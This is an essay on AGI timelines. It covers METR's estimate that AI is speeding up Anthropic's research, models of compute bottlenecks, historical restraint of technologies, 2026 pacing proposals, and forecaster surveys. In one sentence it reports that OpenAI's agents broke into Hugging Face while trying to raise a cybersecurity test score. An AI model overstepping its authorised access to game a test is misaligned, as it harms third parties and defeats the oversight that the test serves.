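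AI that does AI research could shorten timelines greatly. In the earlier example of three breakthroughs in sequence, each arriving at a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of waiting more than ten years was 42%. If AI tripled the rate, that chance would fall below 1%.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. It saw scores for unreleased models but did not try them.

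Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, shows the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimates that the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

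The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

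METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

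Part of the acceleration may instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning, as nostalgebraist suspects. METR thinks the newest unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. But a new training method can also produce a lasting change. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A lasting change therefore does not show that AI systems doing research caused the acceleration.

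METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit may be good, but outsiders cannot check them, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year is especially important for timelines, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

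Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which may have given it a reason to make its research look fast, but its earlier public statements were more modest than its private ones. In August, it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, in a private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

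### Why twice the progress might take ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra first separates algorithms from chips. Both raise effective compute, but AI researchers mainly speed up the algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If chips still contribute one, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so they must improve three times as fast. In general, if algorithms normally supply a share *s* of progress, doubling the total requires them to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. With a share of two thirds, that is 2.5 times. She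 uses a range of two to three times because METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share are both uncertain.

The second step turns faster algorithmic progress into labour, meaning all the thinking, coding and other work that researchers do. They also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are equally important, in the sense that

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

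With the same compute, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The third step allows for good ideas running out. Suppose algorithms normally become twice as efficient every year, and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much labour as the last. A company can keep up by hiring 50% more researchers a year. If AI triples the pace, the company makes three doublings a year, and the labour it needs rises about 3.4-fold. Hiring supplies only a 1.5-fold increase, so AI's contribution must grow 2.25-fold that year to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the necessary speed-up may reach about tenfold after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain.

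A tenfold speed-up in this sense is a bigger gain than having ten times as many employees, because the extra employees would duplicate each other's work and spend time in meetings. Cotra compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world.

The answer depends heavily on the second step. If labour mattered more than compute and had an exponent of three quarters instead of one half, the same progress would require only 2.5 to 4.3 times as much labour. If labour had an exponent of one quarter, the same progress would require 16 to 81 times as much, and it is hard to believe that any current AI adds that much. Either compute limits progress less than an exponent of one quarter implies, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

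Cotra finds some support in estimates from Anthropic's staff. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they answered by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because people find it hard to estimate such speed-ups accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar questions about an earlier survey, such as how long people spent answering.

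Counting lines of code does not help much either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code may be for handy tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### A forecast moves to 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecast. In August, Lifland and colleagues had written that their timelines were slightly shorter and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. At that time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. In November, all the forecasters expected a SAR in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed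 development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), their closest equivalent to AGI, would arrive before 2028.

They estimated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This is close to what one gets by taking 80% of METR's extra 0.9. They then used several methods to forecast when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
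|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
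| Their earlier model, keeping only the simulated futures that match a 1.7-fold pace | February 2027 |

If the earlier model must also match a 1.2-fold pace in May 2026, it gives a later date than February, because this requirement rules out many of the futures with the fastest growth.

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their dates may be too late. But the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same estimate by METR or on what staff say about their own speed. If Anthropic's progress has a different cause, most of these dates will be too early.

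The earlier model had also just made a bad forecast. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's structure and its inputs but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations is how the model treated coding systems just short of the Automated Coder. They also infer that each extra ECI point has recently sped up research more than earlier points did.

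A forecaster who gets a surprising measurement has to decide whether to doubt the model or the measurement. Suppose someone accepts the model's 4% chance of an acceleration this large, and thinks METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that the acceleration is real is then only 25%. If that 10% were 1%, the chance would be 77%. Changing a forecast as much as the AI Futures Project did therefore requires great trust in METR or little trust in the old model.

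There was already reason to distrust the model. Mowshowitz notes that six weeks earlier, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, it had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, and he had not expected so many people to be surprised. Still, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for this year, so the model was not unusually pessimistic compared with people who follow the subject closely.

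### When researchers are waiting for chips

The strongest reason to think the loop could stall is that ideas need testing. Someone may invent a promising training method in an afternoon, but finding out whether it works can take weeks on thousands of chips. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint if research labour became abundant. One said the queue of experiments was already too long for extra thinking to help enormously.

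Ege Erdil similarly objects that companies' algorithms improved while their research staff and computing power were both growing, so past progress does not show what adding researchers without more chips would have achieved.

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses one that includes Cotra's square root as a special case. If compute and labour have equal weight, it is

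research output = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, each measured as a multiple of its starting amount. The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, shows how easily extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*).

Substitution is easy if researchers with more time can design smaller experiments, catch bugs before wasting a training run, and learn more from old results. It is hard if they mostly have to wait for the next large run. The table shows how many times faster research goes when labour grows and compute stays fixed:

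| Substitution | σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Fairly hard | 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Cotra's assumption | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| Easy | 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The difference between hard and easy substitution is only a factor of 2.4 with ten times the labour, but a factor of 15 with a hundred times. A small speed-up today is therefore weak evidence about whether a much larger one is possible, so a sceptic can accept that AI helps researchers now and still expect the loop to stall.

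METR's result counts against the case in the first row, where substitution is hardest. If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they must improve 2.4 times as fast for AI to raise the overall pace 1.7-fold, and in that row not even an infinite number of researchers could achieve this. But the limit on how much faster algorithms can improve rises to 3.3 times if compute has a weight of 0.3 instead of one half, so a company that started out short of researchers could gain more. And if Anthropic's real acceleration is only 1.4-fold, with 80% of it due to AI, algorithms need to improve just 1.6 times as fast, which is possible even in the first row with about five times the labour.

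Direct attempts to measure σ have not settled the question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* fits its formula to data from leading laboratories and finds that compute and labour are substitutes in one version. In another, which allows for the growing size of the largest models, it finds that they are complements, meaning that extra labour is of little use without extra chips.

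AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. But better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can test more ideas. If researchers halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can train twice as many of those models with the same chips. This helps less if they can learn what they need only from frontier models, which keep getting larger.

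Forethought estimates that if AI fully automated AI research, software progress would initially be 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median estimate of 8. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year and AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Improving algorithms alone would take about 6.3 years to provide that increase. An eightfold speed-up would cut the wait to about nine months, and a twofold one to just over three years. Even the low end of the range would lead to AGI well before 2036 if automation comes soon and the faster pace lasts.

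### Will the ideas run out first?

Whether the pace lasts depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose too that the first doubling takes six months.

If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers will finish the second in 4.5 months, and the third will take about 3.4 months. Ten doublings, which make algorithms about 1,000 times as efficient, will take less than two years. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second will take nine months, the third 13.5 months, and all ten about 57 years.

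Both cases have a feedback loop. In the first, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the work, and in the second it grows more slowly. New chips and human researchers would speed up the second case considerably, but most of the progress would come from them rather than the loop. The simple example also leaves out the time experiments take, which would slow progress in both cases.

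Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but it studied an early stage of automation. The first year of AI-assisted research may be unusually productive because researchers have a backlog of ideas they never had time to try, and they will need new ideas once they have worked through it.

Algorithmic efficiency must also have a limit. If the best possible algorithms are only 50 times as efficient as today's best, a feedback loop that improves only software will stop after a 50-fold gain. The brain learns from far less data than a language model does, which is some reason to think that large improvements remain.

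### Research interns

Coding is only part of research, and AI is much better at coding than at deciding what to study. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated research intern, a goal it set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

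By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human time, up from less than one before June. Kahn calls this more than three days of research output, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved, so eight hours spent on a dead end would count as a full working day.

OpenAI's other figures show how much the agents still depend on people. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, so the agents cannot account for all of the increase.

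These limits make Cotra's tenfold speed-up harder to believe, at least if other companies resemble OpenAI. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who used to spend 20% of the week choosing experiments and interpreting results cannot work more than five times as fast unless AI speeds up that part too. For a tenfold speed-up, at most 10% of the old work can stay at its old pace. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks.

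Fast agents can partly make up for weak judgement. A researcher who can quickly try all ten ideas does not have to guess which one is best. But trying all ten takes ten times as many chips as trying only the right one, so poor judgement makes a chip shortage worse. An AI with excellent research judgement would help with both problems, because it would run fewer useless experiments.

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that AI could do so soon. METR also acknowledges that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

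That last possibility matters most to someone who thinks AGI needs new basic ideas. Progress on gradable tasks could speed up through improvements to existing methods, while breakthroughs still arrived at the old rate. The chance of a long wait would then be unchanged, even if every benchmark improved twice as fast.

AI will probably still contribute something to breakthroughs. Some missing ideas may already exist in another field, as belief propagation did, and a model trained on both literatures is well placed to find the connection. Other ideas may have looked promising for years without anyone having time to test them properly, and agents can help test them. AI would help least with ideas that depend on a question nobody has thought to ask.

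It would therefore take more than a missed deadline at OpenAI to produce a slow timeline. If the automated researcher planned for March 2028 arrived five years late, more than three years would still remain before the end of 2036. For AGI to come after 2036, the automated researcher would have to take even longer to arrive, or run short of chips or ideas once it did.

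## What counts as intervention, and how much delay could it buy?

Lifland and colleagues' early dates are for a world going "as fast as is technically feasible". In the real world, laws, lawsuits, local opposition and cautious executives can slow development. The default argument leads to different predictions depending on whether these are exceptions to the default or part of it.

### A claim that cannot fail

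Suppose it is 2045 and AGI has not arrived because towns everywhere refused to let companies build data centres. Someone who believes the default argument could say it still holds, because people prevented AGI. They could say the same if copyright rulings had bankrupted the companies. If every human obstacle counts as prevention, almost no outcome could show the argument to be false.

To make the claim testable, *intervention* has to mean a decision that slows or stops the development of more capable AI, made by people who want that effect or knowingly accept it. This includes treaties, bans and companies' own pauses. It also includes a law that requires proof of safety before training, even if the law's supporters would welcome fast progress afterwards. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace counts such requirements as slowing AI because they imply slower progress. She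 also counts a general fall in funding, which is too broad here because it may not be deliberate.

Lawsuits and local protests usually don't count as intervention because they aren't meant to stop AGI. An author who sues over pirated books wants to be paid, and a village that blocks a data centre may only want quiet and cheap electricity. If obstacles like these permanently prevented AGI, the default argument would be wrong, because AGI would have failed to arrive even though no one had intervened to stop it.

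"By default" can also mean what will happen if people behave as they usually do, and people usually regulate technologies that frighten them. On that reading, AI laws are part of the default, so a slow timeline becomes likelier even without a technical barrier. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI would come after 2036 even if nobody slowed it. In the other 80% of cases, they give a 30% chance that governments will delay it past 2036. The total chance of a slow timeline is then 44%. A reader who takes the 20% as a prediction of what will happen will be much too confident in an early date.

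### Nuclear power, cloning and germ weapons

Grace thinks people underestimate how often societies hold back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples include geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the research group AI Impacts lists three such cases that it has investigated, including nuclear power, and eleven more that look plausible but that it has not checked.

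In the early 1960s, protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and local campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but American regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s, and cost nine times as much. American companies have finished only two of the reactors they started between 1978 and 2023. AI Impacts is unsure whether activists planned this or regulators had no reason to want new plants, so even fifty years later it is hard to say whether the near-halt was an intervention or friction.

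Italy gave up nuclear power deliberately. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided on a slow phase-out around the turn of the century, reversed that decision, then resumed the phase-out after Fukushima and shut its last reactors in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution.

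Democracies can therefore keep up expensive restraint for decades. But France expanded nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors and sells some of it to Italy. Italy's voters could decide only what Italy built. Similarly, one country's restraint would not prevent AGI if another country built it.

Human cloning is a better example of restraint that held everywhere. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and many countries soon outlawed cloning people. Thirty years later, there is still no proven case of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

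All this happened without a binding treaty. After four years of debate, the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, calls its wording ambiguous and finds no practical progress towards a binding convention since. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a 2026 review, reports that there is still an international consensus against cloning people. National laws and scientists' fear of disgrace seem to have been enough. A scientist in China who broke a related taboo by editing the genes of human embryos went to prison after the babies were born.

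This restraint was easier because cloning primates is hard and few people want a clone. Researchers who cloned monkeys in 2018 managed it only with cells from fetuses. The consensus broke down where cloning was more valuable. Many scientists wanted to clone embryos for medical research, and countries with active stem cell programmes, including Britain, opposed the 2005 declaration and kept that work legal.

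A government that wants a banned weapon may build it secretly if nobody can check, as happened with biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the treaty, secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Russia admitted the truth in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force. Korzekwa (2023) warns in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* that governments will defy strong norms if they can do so secretly, and the Soviet programme is his best example.

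### Would AI be harder to restrain?

Korzekwa thinks AI might be more tempting than the technologies in the historical cases, mainly because AI companies, which already have paying customers, can keep more of the value they create. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. Korzekwa considers this difficulty in collecting payment the biggest reason to doubt that the historical cases show much resistance to temptation.

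AI is also no longer a young field. Climate scientists could keep geoengineering research off the agenda while hardly anyone's career depended on it, and the taboo collapsed once a famous colleague broke it in 2006. Enforcement would be harder too, because a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, whereas a data centre training an AI looks much like one updating a search engine. The risk from nuclear plants grows roughly in proportion to their number, but a single AI system might endanger everyone, in which case restraint as effective as it has been for nuclear power would still fail.

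The other difficulty is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard comparison, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. Grace thinks this is the wrong game if AI might destroy the racers. In her version, two rivals choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each player ten units. A player's average result is then:

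| | You build | You hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Your rival builds | −6 | −10 |
| Your rival holds back | −1 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable once each expects it of the other. With the same payoffs, however, building is better whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is better whatever the other does if it is above 90%.

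Grace made these numbers up, and the result depends heavily on the size of the disaster. If the disaster meant losing 100 units instead of ten, mutual restraint would become stable at any risk above about 8%. Surveyed AI researchers gave a median of 5% to 10% for human extinction from AI, which is close to that threshold. But a player who expects the other to build should still build at any risk up to 90%, so each side needs a way to check what the other is doing.

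Every extra competitor makes it harder to get all developers to hold back. If ten developers each independently have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only 35%. But the number of serious competitors is still small because few organisations can afford enough chips.

### The pauses and proposals of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

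OpenAI slowed down again in September, when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Nobody seems to have estimated how much this delayed AGI, but the delay was probably small, since cancelling a release does not stop research and customers waited a few extra weeks for a new flagship model.

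More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The letter does not delay anything by itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked for the ability to slow down later and did not call for a slowdown now.

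In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed putting independent evaluators inside every leading company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment, and had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

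A day later, the AI Futures Project published estimates of how much these measures would delay three milestones: dangerous capabilities, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI is the closest of the three to AGI. The figures in the table are medians from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
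|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | SAR: about 2 weeks; TED-AI: about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | SAR: about 2 months; TED-AI: 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The other two are generous, because they assume that Anthropic keeps its 14-day wait throughout rapid self-improvement, and that the legal wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. All three are rough, because they come from modelling by a group whose main model had just badly underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. But they would have to be too low by a factor of twenty or more for any of these measures to delay AGI from 2027 to after 2036.

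The legal waiting period could grow, since Amodei would let an agency lengthen it substantially. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. An AI agency with the same incentives might keep extending the wait, much as American regulators kept adding rules for reactors. A mild law could therefore lead to a long delay that few of its supporters would have voted for.

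Other proposals aim for a long delay from the start. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason magazine. Congress has not passed it. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its six authors believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

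### Why six weeks can shrink to three days

Anthropic delayed one large training run but continued smaller experiments, so when the run starts in January, it can use better methods than it would have used in November. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of research makes the same chips about 14% more effective. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises about 30% in six weeks, so better algorithms alone would recover almost half of the lost progress. Anthropic can also use the idle chips for experiments, and the model after this one need not be late.

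A waiting period causes more delay because it slows the research feedback loop. Each new model starts helping researchers later, which delays the next model, and that model then has to wait too. This is why Lifland estimates a longer delay for TED-AI than for a SAR.

A company that stops alone can delay the first AGI only by about the length of its lead, unless its rivals depend on its discoveries. If the leading company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year, the rival gets to AGI about two months after the leader would have. Anthropic made the same point about a pause by one laboratory, saying "It would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary on Amodei's September essay).

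Amodei hopes voluntary steps will spread. He says that when Anthropic attracts recruits with some responsible practice, other companies become much more interested in that practice. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

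### What a ten-year delay would take

The limit that applies to a company also applies to a country. If the United States is a year ahead of China and stops for ten years, China could build AGI about a year after the United States would have. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long", so he concludes that the two countries probably need a deal.

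An American halt would slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from American models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States also has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips. But Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

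An agreement would also have to account for better algorithms. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted one in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous research. If a treaty froze training compute but didn't restrict research, better algorithms could still raise effective compute 1,000-fold. This would happen by early 2033 if algorithms improved threefold a year, or by about 2037 if they improved 1.9-fold a year. To prevent it, the treaty would have to lower the compute limit every year or restrict research as well.

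Limits on research would be much harder to verify than limits on hardware. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could probably find most of the hardware. They would have more trouble telling what the chips were computing, and could easily miss a small team with a better algorithm. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, it pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The best known of these agreements was signed in 1987. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites while the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a banned missile. An AI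 treaty that lasted thirty years would more than cover a slow timeline, but its inspectors would find it much harder to keep track of algorithms than to count missiles.

It is unclear whether China would agree. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's idea as a conditional, collective pause across laboratories in several countries, subject to effective verification, but it only summarises the proposal and makes no offer. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would require much less cooperation than allowing inspectors into each other's data centres. Grace thinks Americans give up on China too easily, because if fear of China is all that stops the United States from slowing down, China could propose a joint slowdown and expect the Americans to accept. She also notes that countries with very different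 cultures have often become similarly cautious about risky technologies without a treaty.

Any agreement the two governments signed would then have to survive three American presidential elections before the end of 2036. Germany reversed its nuclear power policy twice in about a decade. But opinion can also shift quickly in favor of restrictions after an accident, as it did after Fukushima, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will might change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. An agreement that looks hopeless in December 2026 could look achievable after a disaster that AI had clearly caused.

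A slow timeline would require much less intervention if AGI is harder to build than the AI Futures Project thinks. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2035, a two-year delay would be enough, and ordinary national laws might cause that delay even without China's participation, provided the leading country was two years ahead. Technical difficulty and political resistance could therefore produce a slow timeline together, even if neither would do so alone.

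People who agree about all this can still disagree about whether a long delay would be good. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, because he does not think anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligence safe. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks AI can be safe if its makers take enough care, that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI. He also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of one that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

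## What do forecasters expect, and how good is their record?

In 2026, groups of experienced forecasters gave dates about twenty years apart for when AGI would be 50% likely to have arrived. They were answering different questions, and some answered before the year's biggest results. Several of the best-known forecasters also changed their dates during the year, a few more than once.

### What experts thought in May

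The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a poll that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The poll defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

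The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date is 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2039 to 20% and moves the 50% date to the late 2050s. The typical expert on this panel therefore put the chance of a slow timeline above 80%, though this calculation treats medians from separate questions as one person's answers.

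The wording may also make the forecast date later, because a sceptical panel could take years to agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of question before. In the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*, readers objected that an earlier question had asked people to predict what other panellists would say, and the institute corrected its report.

The panel's nearer forecasts suggest that many experts expected progress to slow sharply. When the poll opened, the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months, but gave only a 50% chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. That implies a doubling every two to three years after 2026. On 8 May, while the poll was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart with a horizon of 3 hours and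 6 minutes.

Everyone on the panel answered months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the 2050 forecast reflects what experts thought in the spring. The proof need not change anyone's forecast for management or law, however.

### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction and revise it later, expect AGI much sooner. In a snapshot taken sometime between July and October 2026, which covered about 1,900 forecasters, their median forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030. They gave a 25% chance that it would come before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would come after October 2036, so they put the chance of a slow timeline at just under a quarter.

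Their question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a model car from written instructions. The robot task goes beyond what AGI requires, but a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a department. For a "weakly general" system, which must pass easier tests, the median forecast was September 2027.

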